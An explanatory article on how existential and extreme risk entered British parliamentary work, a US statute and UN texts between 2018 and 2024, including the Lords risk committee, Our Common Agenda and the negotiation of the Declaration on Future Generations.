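# Existential risk in government and United Nations policy, 2018–2024

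## What existential risk means, and how it entered national politics

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. For most of its short history, the idea was largely confined to philosophers, a few research centres and their donors. Between 2017 and 2024, it entered the work of a British parliamentary group, a report by the UN Secretary-General and a text adopted by the UN General Assembly.

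### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of permanent harm to humanity's future, whereas a global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. If a pandemic killed half of the people now alive, about four billion would remain, roughly the world's population in the mid-1970s, and their descendants could rebuild. A pandemic that killed everyone would cause only twice as many deaths, but nobody would be left to rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also count as existential, even if most people survived it.

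Governments mostly prefer the looser term "extreme risk", which in British and UN documents means an unlikely event with very severe effects, whether or not it threatens extinction. The House of Lords select committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) sets the threshold at "widespread damage to many aspects of our society" and includes regional events.

Longtermism is the view that people today should treat making the distant future go well as one of their main moral priorities. It gives one reason to care about extinction, which is that all the people who might have lived in the future never would. People can reject longtermism, as many philosophers do, and still want to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them and everyone else. The UN's 2024 Declaration on Future Generations defines future generations as all generations that do not yet exist, which excludes young people alive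 today. British campaigners have used the phrase more loosely, often including today's children.

### What each document is worth

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is a registered, informal group of British MPs and peers interested in one subject. It has no public funding or formal powers, so ministers can ignore its reports. A select committee has more authority because Parliament appoints it and it can demand papers and witnesses. The government also replies to its recommendations but may reject them all.

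Reports by the UN Secretary-General, the organisation's chief official, make proposals to member states but do not commit them to anything. *Our Common Agenda* (2021) is one example. General Assembly resolutions are adopted by the states themselves, so they show what governments were willing to accept in public. The Assembly can use resolutions to settle the UN's budget and create UN bodies and posts. Its resolutions on how states should behave are recommendations, which carry political weight but generally have no legal force.

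### A group for people not yet born

The British story starts with a research project by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, members of a Cambridge student society, who compared how different countries represent people who do not exist yet. Their paper, reprinted in an anthology as Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), recommends an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) on future generations, an expert panel to advise it and, in the longer term, a formal select committee. The students set up the APPG in October 2017 with help from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre co-founded by the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees, who sits in the House of Lords, became one of the group's first officers. WordDisk's *All Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* dates the official launch to 2018.

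The group's public theme was short-termism more than extinction. FDSD, a charity that works on democracy and sustainable development, described a group for "combating short-termism", with briefings on catastrophic risks among its planned activities. The founders' reasoning is plainer in the announcement by CSER, which hoped for better discussions about "future generations, and hence existential risk". The argument is that politicians who think only as far as the next election will neglect unlikely disasters, so reducing short-termism should also reduce existential risk. It is also much easier to recruit MPs to oppose short-termism than to prevent extinction. The phrase "future generations" already had a legal precedent in Wales, which passed a Future Generations Act in 2015.

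Sam Hilton, who ran the group's secretariat from March 2019, was open about this kind of calculation. In *APPG on Future Generations impact report*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name weeatquince (2020), Hilton advised other campaigners to fit their message to "what will currently resonate with political leaders". The group's mission, as given in the same report, does name "existential and catastrophic risks". CSER's own researchers did not avoid the term "existential risk" when they wrote to officials. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) used it in the title of their evidence to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, which they called *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*.

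With the softer vocabulary, nobody can tell how much of the original concern remained. The secretariat counted how often speakers in Parliament said "future generations", and adjusted for the total amount of talk by comparing the phrase with the word "and". By 2020 the rate was about two and a half times what it had been when the group began. Some of that came from debates on the group's own bill, which Hilton had not managed to separate out. The count may also include peers who were thinking of pensions or rivers rather than existential risk.

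Student volunteers ran the group until March 2019, when Hilton, a former civil servant, took over with Caroline Baylon, whose background was in defence and foresight. The group's money came from charitable funds, several of them close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Membership rose from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021, according to Hilton's later history of the group, *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025). Joining is free, so median attendance at events may be a better sign of interest. *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) gives that median as 13. It also puts the group's costs for the 13 months from June 2020 at £63,500, enough for about 1.7 full-time staff, which is tiny by the standards of lobbying.

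### From a request in the Lords to the risk register

The group's main claimed result concerns how the British government decides which disasters to plan for. Officials keep a classified list, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. For each risk, a department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario". According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), this is the worst plausible version of the event after planners exclude highly unlikely versions. This method is sensible for planning for floods, but it tends to exclude the cases that existential-risk researchers worry about.

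Early in the pandemic, Hilton, Rees and 16 other members of the APPG asked the House of Lords for a special committee on risk assessment. The Lords agreed, though they set up only three such committees that year, and appointed it on 15 October 2020 with Rees among its twelve members. Meanwhile, Hilton and Baylon wrote a paper on British risk management, which the APPG launched in February 2021. The committee did not result from this launch, since the request and the paper were separate efforts to influence how Britain manages risk.

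The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the paper influenced officials. Brian and Hilton cite a private email from November 2020, in which Cabinet Office staff committed to reviewing the method, and the government's public promise "to review our approach to risk assessment" in its March 2021 Integrated Review of security and foreign policy. They also cite a letter in which the deputy national security adviser thanked Hilton for contributing to the Integrated Review. They say the government commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering's external review of the method in June 2021. The Academy dates the commission to January, which complicates their case because the paper was not launched until February, although Hilton and Baylon had already written it.

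The Lords committee was much better equipped than the APPG. It heard 85 witnesses, received 99 written submissions and read a restricted version of the National Security Risk Assessment. In its December 2021 report, the committee severely criticised the government's risk assessment system. It found that the system was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks and looked only two years ahead, which is too short for rare or slow-moving events. It also found that the system's chart of likelihood against impact could create false confidence. Before Covid-19, the government had projected 100 deaths from a new infectious disease.

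The House of Lords committee asked for a five-year horizon, with 15-year assessments of slow, unlikely and the most significant risks. It wanted several scenarios for a risk that could take several forms, and an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer, who would audit the plans. The last proposal mattered most for extreme risks, because departments are seldom questioned about neglecting an event nobody has seen.

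The government replied in March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). It accepted nine of the thirty recommendations outright, agreed with the "principle" of eighteen, deferred one and refused two. The two it refused, pay for emergency volunteers and a legal duty on infrastructure operators to publish continuity plans, have little to do with extinction. It agreed with the principle of some recommendations without fully committing to them. It deferred a decision on the independent office and made no commitment on the 15-year assessments. It would look up to five years ahead "where appropriate", but no more than two years ahead for many malicious risks, which it considered too uncertain to judge beyond that.

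The committee may not deserve all the credit for the improvements it proposed. In its response, the Cabinet Office wrote that it had already identified many of them separately, through its own reviews and a report by the National Audit Office. This is plausible because Covid-19 had just exposed the system's weaknesses to everyone, and officials had probably noticed some of them. However, governments often make this claim about other people's ideas.

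The committee could not follow the matter up, since it ceased to exist on the day it published. Later changes came piecemeal:

- In September 2022 the UK Government created a Resilience Directorate, so that preparing for disasters had its own staff, apart from those who respond to them. In 2025 it put the two back together.
- In July 2025 it published its first assessment of medium- and long-term risks, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them.
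- By July 2026 the main assessment looked two to five years ahead, and expert panels with independent chairs reviewed each risk, according to a progress report by the Cabinet Office (2026), in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*.

The longer horizon and the outside reviewers are improvements, and close to what the committee wanted, but the Cabinet Office still builds every entry around a reasonable worst case. The newest public edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on the same day as the progress report. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks in it, including cyber attacks on water and police systems and interference in elections. These are serious disruptions, but a country recovers from them. When the government considers something closer to an existential risk, it does so outside the Register. In February 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis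 answered a written question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on whether the next Register would cover loss of control over AI. Jarvis made no promise, but said that such scenarios were in a separate AI risk register that the science department keeps.

### The bill and the Scottish plan

In its other campaigns, the group sought new legislation. Lord Bird, its co-chair, introduced a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill modelled on Welsh law. The bill would have created a UK commissioner to represent people not yet born and required an assessment of how each policy change would affect them. Boris Johnson and other party leaders pledged support for such a law before the 2019 election, but a few months later his government said it could not support the bill as it stood. A redrafted version reached committee stage in the Lords in 2021, but Hilton's 2025 list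 of the group's achievements includes no such Act.

In Scotland, Philippa Whitford, an MP of the governing Scottish National Party (SNP) and a vice-chair of the APPG, got a resolution for a similar law passed at the party's conference in November 2020. The party put a version in its manifesto, and a minister then became responsible for appointing a commissioner. A consultation in 2023 drew mixed views on whether Scotland needed one. Scotland still had no commissioner by December 2025, and Hilton thought the remaining bill, from a backbencher, was unlikely to pass before the 2026 election.

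### Scoring the result

Hilton's review is unusual because few campaigners go back after five years to check whether their victories lasted. It gives each result an impact rating and two percentages. The first, attribution, is the organisation's share of the meaningful work done by actors outside government, so it adds up to 100% across all the organisations involved. The second, the counterfactual score, is the chance that the change would not have happened without the organisation, and it can add up to far more than 100% across organisations.

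Attribution and counterfactual scores can differ widely. If ten organisations each take one equal and indispensable step, each has an attribution of 10% and a counterfactual score of 100%. If one charity does all the lobbying for a reform that officials had already decided on, its attribution is 100% and its counterfactual score is close to zero.

| Result | Impact, 2021 → 2025 | Attribution, 2021 → 2025 | Counterfactual, 2021 → 2025 |
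|---|---|---|---|
| UK risk review (with the Lords committee in 2025) | High → medium | 85% → 50% | 67% → 67% |
| Scottish commissioner plan | Medium → low | 95% → 45% | 95% → 95% |

Both attributions fell because other organisations had continued the work. For the risk review, Hilton names the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that pressed the government to adopt the recommendations. To Hilton's credit, these corrections all go against the group.

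The review is less convincing on the counterfactual scores, which it left unchanged. When Brian and Hilton first chose 67%, they explained that before writing the paper they would have put the chance of a government review happening anyway below 10%. They then succeeded so easily that they suspected their push was in line with the government's own plans. The Cabinet Office's 2022 response strengthens that suspicion, so a lower figure seems right, though nobody can say how much lower. The Scottish 95% has a similar weakness, because if other organisations kept the plan alive after 2021, some of them might have started it. That figure is easiest to defend if it refers only to the original manifesto promise, and Scotland has little more than a promise so far.

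The APPG's scores also depend on whose work counts as the group's. In a Lords debate in January 2023, the minister replying described the committee's report as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Rees (Parallel Parliament, 2023, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*). Rees was an officer of the APPG, but he also co-founded CSER and had been a well-known writer on these dangers long before either existed. Whitford was a vice-chair of the APPG and also an SNP politician addressing an SNP conference. The scores look reasonable if their efforts are credited to the APPG, but lower if they would have acted anyway, with some useful help from a small secretariat.

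A self-assessment cannot settle this. Assessors know their own group's work in detail and everyone else's only in outline, so even honest ones tend to give their group too much credit. Brian and Hilton were also writing partly to show funders what an active APPG could do. They make small errors too, such as reporting that more than 32 parliamentarians came to the launch of the risk paper, when their own breakdown gives 23, plus nine officials and staff. The percentages are best read as one informed participant's opinion. A proper test would need interviews with the officials who changed the method, and much of what those officials did is not public.

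Baylon became the APPG's only full-time worker in late 2022 and shifted its focus to defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. In early 2024 Baylon had to step away because of a family emergency. The group had no money for a replacement, and it lost its registration that March. It registered again and resumed events in November 2025. Its inquiry into long-term policymaking, which had heard from former ministers and heads of the civil service, remained unpublished.

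### An American statute

Senator Rob Portman sponsored the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act with support from both parties, and it became law in the United States on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. It uses the words that British campaigners tended to avoid. The U.S. Code defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which is narrower than the usual philosophical sense because it omits permanent loss short of extinction. Global catastrophic risk covers events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, with the head of the federal emergency agency, to report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. Each report must estimate the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and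 consequences. It must also list possible threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood", which the British method sets aside. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, published the first assessment after the one-year deadline. The Act also requires plans for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, but it leaves any reduction of the risks themselves to later decisions.

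## What the UN Secretary-General proposed in Our Common Agenda

The UN took up existential risk less directly than the US Congress did. In a declaration marking the UN's 75th anniversary in September 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, member states asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to report back within a year with recommendations for dealing with "current and future challenges". They also made twelve commitments, including one to prepare for future crises in public health and other areas. The mandate was broad and did not require Guterres to mention human extinction.

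Guterres responded the following September with the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021). Most of its 131 paragraphs cover subjects such as vaccines, poverty, climate change and human rights, and only five deal directly with major risks. He justified including them by arguing that the pandemic had shown how badly governments cooperate in an emergency. He warned that the pandemic "may pale in comparison to future challenges" if they did not learn from it.

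### The five paragraphs on risk

Guterres discussed extinction using the economic idea of global public goods, which benefit everyone and which no state can provide alone, such as the control of infectious disease. When states fail to provide these goods, he argued, the result is global public "bads", or serious risks. Some of these are existential, because nuclear weapons gave humanity "the power to bring about its own extinction". He added that new technology, climate change and diseases that spread from animals had brought "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" on several connected fronts. In this passage, he tied only nuclear weapons specifically to extinction. He described the other dangers with a single phrase that covers three levels of severity, so readers cannot tell which of them he thought could end humanity.

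The Secretary-General agreed that the UN needed better definitions of these risks, but he did not want to wait for governments to agree on them before acting. He compared the duty to act to the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying environmental protection. He also argued that preparing for these risks costs far less than failing to prepare.

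Guterres was sensible not to wait for an agreed definition, since 193 governments could argue about one for years. However, this left the word "existential" very loose, and in an earlier chapter he applied it to large-scale disinformation. Moorhouse and Balwit (2021) called this use "dispiritingly inappropriate" in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, written for the effective altruism movement.

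Guterres also wanted preparations that would work for any type of crisis, because nobody knows whether the next one will be a pandemic, a war, a cyberattack, a nuclear event or an experiment gone wrong. This approach suits what every emergency requires, such as data, money and a way to convene leaders quickly. It is less useful for prevention, because the measures that prevent a nuclear war have little in common with those that prevent a laboratory leak, and addressing extinction risk depends almost entirely on prevention. Guterres began the passage by calling for an "overarching prevention agenda", but one of the two instruments he attached to it would study risks and the other would respond to crises that had already begun.

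### Foresight and emergencies

The Futures Lab would bring together the UN's work on the long term. It would assess how major policies might affect the future, report on large trends and catastrophic risks, and help governments do similar work. UN staff would run it with outside experts, and Guterres presented it as a step the UN would take itself, without waiting for member states to decide. He had set up a Futures Lab Network by February 2024, according to *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof'* (Day, 2024), a note for the UN's research university.

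The UN would also give member states a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years. The report would draw on the Futures Lab, outside experts and existing work such as the International Monetary Fund's annual early warning exercise. Because it would follow a fixed schedule, it would not depend on a crisis or on anyone's permission. But unlike the American law of 2022, Guterres's proposal did not require any estimate of likelihood, so a list of worrying trends would have met his description. Governments would also not have to act on the findings.

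The Emergency Platform, a more ambitious idea, would bring together national leaders, UN agencies, international lenders, companies, charities and scientists during a major crisis of any kind. It would not be a permanent body. In the 2021 version, the platform would be "triggered automatically" once a crisis was large enough. This is attractive because governments can waste the first weeks of a disaster deciding who should meet. But an automatic trigger needs a threshold, such as a number of deaths or of countries affected, and Guterres left it to be decided later.

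Governments liked the proposal but asked what would activate it. Guterres replied in a March 2023 policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks*. The Secretary-General would decide when to activate it, after consulting the president of the General Assembly, the relevant national authorities, the agencies concerned and, "as appropriate", the president of the Security Council. The decision would depend on how severe the crisis was, how far it reached, how many sectors it affected and whether existing arrangements were sufficient. Guterres set no numerical thresholds for these criteria.

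The brief still used the word "automatically", but now it meant that the Secretary-General could convene a platform without a new vote, under a "standing authority" that the General Assembly would grant once. The crisis itself would no longer trigger a platform. This is more realistic, since somebody has to judge whether a crisis is bad enough, but it gives one official a good deal of discretion. To reassure governments, Guterres promised full respect for sovereignty, regular reports to the Assembly and a fixed period for each platform, although the Secretary-General could extend it. Agencies would lend staff from a list agreed in advance, and existing budgets would cover the first costs.

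The platform would deal with "complex global shocks", events that severely disrupt the lives of a large share of the world's population and spread from one sector to others. Guterres counted at least two this century, Covid-19 and the 2022 rise in the cost of living. He had already set up a smaller crisis group on food, energy and finance to deal with the second. Neither shock came close to causing human extinction. His list of possible future shocks includes pandemics, biological accidents and attacks, the loss of digital networks and a major event in outer space. War and nuclear events were on the 2021 list but are not on this one, although a broad entry on disruption to trade, money and travel could cover some of their effects. Guterres did not explain the change, but one plausible reason is that the five permanent members of the Security Council all have nuclear weapons and regard war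 as the Council's business.

### A voice for people not yet born

The Special Envoy for Future Generations would represent people not yet born, within the UN and in its dealings with governments. In 2021 Guterres also wanted the Envoy to steer the UN's first steps in long-term planning, including the Futures Lab. He narrowed the job in another March 2023 brief, the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), in which the Envoy would advise and advocate but "would not be operational". The work would include advising on how policies might affect later generations, connecting national bodies for future generations with one another and perhaps reporting to the General Assembly each year. Guterres said he intended to appoint someone, but in February 2024 Day still described the appointment as planned.

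The Trusteeship Council, one of the UN's principal organs, supervised territories on their way to independence and has been inactive since 1994, when the last of them became independent. Guterres invited member states to turn it into a forum that would act on behalf of future generations and advise on global risks and shared resources such as the atmosphere and the high seas. This would have given future generations representation in a principal organ of the UN, but it depended entirely on governments agreeing to the change. Lynch (2022), in *DevExplains*, an article for the development news site Devex, reported that the United States and other key members of the Security Council had effectively blocked the proposal because they did not want to reopen the UN Charter for negotiation.

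In 2023 Guterres gave up on his earlier proposal and suggested a commission on future generations, which the General Assembly could create as a subsidiary body. It would discuss the Envoy's assessments, compare what different countries had tried and give guidance, but make no decisions. He thought anything weaker would probably repeat the UN's habit of making strong promises with no practical means of keeping them.

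The last proposal was a Declaration on Future Generations, which governments would negotiate and adopt. The Oxford political scientist Hale suggested in *‘Our Common Agenda’*, a response published the day the report came out, that such a declaration could give future people legal standing. Guterres had proposed only a statement of duties, a way to share good practice, and some monitoring of how governments handle long-term problems.

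His 2023 brief on future generations expands this into sixteen suggested elements. They include a definition that separates future generations from young people alive today, a duty to protect them from foreseeable harm, and a commitment to the continued existence of humanity. Governments would also recognise that they live in "an era of existential threats". Guterres therefore intended his strongest language about extinction for a statement of principles, and designed the emergency procedure around lesser disasters.

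### A century or a million years

In 2021 Guterres wanted the Envoy to represent people "expected to be born over the coming century". He put the number of people still to be born by 2100 at 10.9 billion, mostly in Africa and Asia. Longtermists think about much longer periods. The philosopher William MacAskill, who popularised longtermism in *What We Owe the Future*, subtitled the book "A million-year view", as Plant (2023) notes in a review. A UN official told Lynch that the Futures Lab's planning horizon was only five to ten years.

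The difference in time horizon matters most when deciding how much to sacrifice to prevent extinction. Longtermists also count everyone who might live after this century, possibly trillions of people, and can use that number to justify large sacrifices now for a very small reduction in risk. Day saw the danger that such numbers would "swamp" present needs, and chose to rely on the simpler claim that ending humanity would be very bad.

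In 2023 Guterres widened the definition of future generations to all people who will come after us, with no end date, but he did not use the longtermist argument. He wrote that there was "no trade-off" between meeting present needs and taking future ones into account. This is roughly true of vaccines and clean energy, which help people now and later, but it cannot be true of everything in a limited budget.

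### Where the language came from

Parts of *Our Common Agenda* sound like longtermist philosophy, and people on both sides have wondered how much longtermists influenced it. The best evidence concerns Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement and wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. Ord wrote *Existential risks to humanity* (2020) for the UN's Human Development Report the year before *Our Common Agenda* was published. He has also advised the UN, according to his official biography, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord*.

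In the most specific account, Moorhouse and Balwit wrote that Ord contributed to the report as an outside expert. They said he stressed that future generations are not just today's young people and urged international institutions to prepare for dangers worse than Covid-19, including existential ones. Both points are in the finished report. One existential-risk researcher commented under their summary that people in the field had been talking to UN officials for more than five years.

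This is good evidence that Ord gave advice, although it comes from people in his own movement. The claim that his advice produced the wording is only an inference. In an annex, Guterres thanked a group of "thought leaders" without naming them. Lynch reported that the drafting team worked under Volker Türk, then Guterres's adviser, but his sources disagreed about what had inspired the report. One insider told him that some contributors drew on *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about a UN agency that defends people not yet born. A UN official denied that the novel had influenced the main authors.

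Similar wording does not prove much. Moorhouse and Balwit thought that the line about nuclear weapons and extinction recalled *The Precipice*, but people have been making that point since the early years of the atomic bomb. Guterres also used the word "long-termism" when he described the Futures Lab, but philosophers were not the only people who used it. Day cites a 2014 article in a journal of pension management, "The Case for Long-Termism."

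The evidence about MacAskill is weaker. The Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), an essay by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach that criticises the report's long-term rhetoric, mentions a question to MacAskill about "his involvement in writing" the report. The phrase, which suggests that he helped write it, is Kaspersen and Wallach's own. In the answer they quote, MacAskill talked about global public goods and the UN's power to bring countries together, and did not describe any part in the drafting, so the essay does not show whether he had one.

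The UN also had its own precedents. The 1945 Charter opens with a promise to save "succeeding generations from the scourge of war". According to Guterres's brief on future generations, 394 General Assembly resolutions had mentioned them by January 2023, the first in 1961. In 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations, which warned of a threat to "the very existence of humankind". In 2013 Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, suggested creating a high commissioner or special envoy for future generations. Governments did not pursue the idea, and only his suggestion of better coordination between UN agencies made progress.

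In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres wrote that the Envoy built on the 2013 proposal and that the Declaration could build on UNESCO's, and he credited earlier commissions and secretaries-general with the idea of a new role for the Trusteeship Council. Half of the six proposals therefore have a documented origin inside the UN. When Lynch wrote about the subject in December 2022, UN officials also pointed to the Charter and distanced themselves from effective altruism. They had an obvious motive to distance themselves, because prosecutors had just charged Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's richest supporters, with fraud. However, the documents support the officials' account of these three proposals.

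Our Common Agenda uses the phrase "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential" to describe risks. Existential-risk researchers classify dangers in these terms, which extend well beyond the Charter's concern with war. The wording most likely came from advice by Ord or others in the field, but confirming this would require the drafts or the advice itself.

Longtermists' surprise at the report also suggests that they did not write most of it. In September 2021 Moorhouse and Balwit described "unexpectedly strong interest" from the UN, and quoted Ord as saying that he had never imagined seeing so many such proposals in a single UN report. Moorhouse and Balwit were cautious about the outcome, since ambitious talk at the UN often leads to nothing, and they encouraged readers to get involved in the planned Summit of the Future.

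The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI, 2022) drew up a plan to engage with the proposals, including the Envoy and the Declaration. Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues (2023), including Ord, published their own ideas for the Declaration's text in *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations*. Guterres had cited an August 2022 version of their paper in his 2023 brief to support his claim that present problems cannot be solved without a longer-term perspective. The citation is only an endnote, but it is firmer evidence of longtermist influence than any for the 2021 report.

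## How governments negotiated the proposals, and what followed

Guterres could publish proposals on his own authority, but they needed member states' consent to become agreed UN texts. In September 2024 governments adopted the Declaration on Future Generations he had wanted. They neither approved nor rejected his proposed Special Envoy, and they replaced his proposed Emergency Platform with a request to think further about the problem.

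### From a first draft to an agreed text

The president of the General Assembly usually appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators for a text of this kind, one from a richer country and one from a developing country, to run the talks and write the drafts. The co-facilitators for the Declaration came from Jamaica and the Netherlands, according to the United Nations' *About the Pact*. Germany and Namibia led the talks on the Pact for the Future, the main agreement, and Sweden and Zambia led those on its other annex, the Global Digital Compact.

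Fiji and the Netherlands led the earlier consultations, which in September 2022 produced an elements paper listing what the Declaration might contain. Jamaica later took over from Fiji, and governments also had an issues paper to discuss. In March 2024 Jamaica and the Netherlands circulated the first full text, the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations*. Governments commented, and the co-facilitators produced three revisions, the United Nations' *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations*, *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* and *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations*.

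When co-facilitators think a draft is nearly ready, they put it under a "silence procedure", in which the text stands unless a government objects before a deadline. An objection reopens the text. Governments objected several times to the Summit texts under this procedure, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). The Pact was still changing nine days before the Summit. Its fourth revision, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), had 58 actions, and the adopted version has 56.

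This method gives co-facilitators a lot of influence, because they decide which comments to put in the next draft. Sixteen countries, including China, Russia, Egypt and Pakistan, complained about the method on 7 October 2024 at the United Nations' *18th plenary meeting* (2024). They had wanted to negotiate line by line, which would have been very slow with 193 governments and would have let any determined minority hold up any sentence. But their complaint had some basis in the rules. The Assembly had decided in 2022 that governments should agree the Summit's texts by consensus in advance, and some governments still disagreed on the morning of the Summit.

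### What the 143 votes were for

On 22 September, nobody was sure the Pact would pass. Guterres had prepared three speeches, for approval, rejection or an unclear result, according to ABC News' *UN nations endorse a 'Pact of the Future'*. Russia opened the meeting by proposing an amendment co-sponsored by Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. The amendment would have added wording against UN intervention in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State" and against duplicating existing work.

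The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against it, according to the United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*. The vote was on whether to consider the amendment, although the Earth Negotiations Bulletin described it as a vote on the amendment itself. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and both annexes without a vote.

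The 143 votes for Congo's motion therefore do not show how many governments were satisfied with the Pact, let alone how many were worried about existential risk. Mexico, for example, seconded the motion although it had hoped to propose its own changes. Adoption without a vote does not show unanimous support either, since Argentina disassociated itself from all three texts and Russia distanced itself from the Pact and the Digital Compact. Russia did accept the Declaration "in its entirety" and cited it as proof that consensus was possible.

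### How the wording changed

The drafts of the Declaration show how far governments moved, and roughly when.

| Subject | Zero draft | First revision | Second revision | Third revision and adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Envoy | "encourage" | "encourage" | "request" | "take note" |
| Future generations' prospects of thriving | "rights", "guaranteed" | "ability", "guaranteed" | "opportunity", "ensured" | "opportunity", "ensured" |
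| Review of the Declaration | Repeated, perhaps every five years | Repeated, perhaps every five years | Every five years | Once |
| Climate justice | "guarantee" | Important | Important "for some" | Important "for some" |

If the Assembly had encouraged Guterres to appoint an Envoy, it would have supported the idea and left the decision to him. A request would have been stronger, since it instructs the UN's staff and gives them grounds to ask for money. "Take note" is weaker than both, because the Assembly decided in 2001 that the phrase means neither approval nor disapproval. The wording on the Envoy therefore became stronger between the first and second revisions and much weaker between the second and third.

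Earlier drafts listed the Envoy as one of four options, joined by "and/or" in square brackets. The other three were a recurring review meeting, a place on the Assembly's agenda and a regular report. Governments settled on one meeting and one report, neither of which needs a permanent office.

The change from "rights" to "opportunity" matters because a right normally creates a duty for somebody else. If future generations had a guaranteed right to thrive, someone might claim it on their behalf against a present-day government, which would be much harder to do with an opportunity. Governments made a similar change on health. The zero draft had them guaranteeing the "rights of future generations" to the highest standard of health, while the adopted text has them protecting a general right to health, meant to benefit present and future generations.

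Governments strengthened the language on past tragedies. The first revision only had them "acknowledging" these tragedies, but the adopted Declaration commits them to "effective measures to remedy" the tragedies and their consequences. Young observers at the Summit still thought the language on youth and future generations had been "watered down", and the drafts mostly support that criticism for future generations.

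The third revision of the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) added a pledge to seek "a safer world without nuclear weapons". The pledge was deleted late in the negotiations, and the adopted Declaration does not mention nuclear weapons, the only danger that Guterres had specifically tied to human extinction in *Our Common Agenda*.

Governments changed the Emergency Platform in the main Pact rather than in the Declaration. *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024) traces the proposal from Action 49 in the May 2024 draft to Action 55 in July, when the text referred to "emergency platforms" instead of a single Platform. It became Action 54 in the final Pact. The operative words in the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* are to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response to complex global shocks "within existing authorities"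 and in consultation with member states.

"Existing authorities" excludes the new standing authority that Guterres had asked for. The text also requires any approach to avoid duplicating the work of UN bodies that already respond to emergencies. It asks the UN to consider approaches, which the UN can do by writing a paper.

The practical loss is smaller than the change in wording suggests. Guterres set up his crisis group on food, energy and finance in 2022 without a platform, and a Secretary-General can still do that. But the UN lacks the advance preparation: agreed criteria, a list of staff whom agencies would lend, and a settled procedure for the first weeks of a crisis.

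### What governments objected to

The speeches at the October meeting show what governments disliked about the package as a whole, but not why they weakened the Envoy and the Emergency Platform, since nobody mentioned either one.

The 16 countries that had wanted line-by-line talks complained most often about sovereignty. Pakistan, speaking for them, regretted that the Pact did not mention the sovereign equality of states or non-interference in their internal affairs. Venezuela warned against duplicating work and against new processes that not all states had agreed to. Russia said that the UN Secretariat should not treat the disputed passages as "guidelines for actions". Cuba did not want a separate proposal about technology to become an excuse to expand the UN's bureaucracy.

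Many developing countries instead saw the Summit mainly as a way to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on poverty, health and other problems. Pakistan, speaking only for itself, insisted that action on those goals should not depend on any other commitment in the Pact. That priority is reasonable for a government that cannot repay its debts, and it leaves little room for an office concerned with future generations.

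Hoffman found that most governments valued the Emergency Platform, but he expected some developing countries and China to see it as a tool of the powerful. He expected them to argue that a crisis would count as a "complex global shock" only once it hurt rich countries, even if it had done far more damage in poorer ones, as the debt crisis had. He does not quote any government making this argument.

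Governments spoke much more openly about nuclear weapons. Egypt regretted that the Declaration had lost its language on disarmament, and Austria regretted that the Pact's disarmament language had become weaker. South Africa blamed the "intransigence" of nuclear-armed states. Russia, by contrast, listed faster nuclear disarmament among the parts of the Pact for which it accepted no obligation.

### Where existential risk survives

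The opening of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) refers to "catastrophic and existential risks". This is a change in what governments are willing to endorse, since *Our Common Agenda* expressed only the Secretary-General's views. But the phrase appears in a description of the state of the world, not in any of the 56 actions to be carried out.

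The word "existential" does not appear in the Declaration, the zero draft or any of the three revisions, so governments did not remove it during the 2024 talks. The passages Guterres suggested in 2023 on existential threats and the continued existence of humanity were not in the first full draft.

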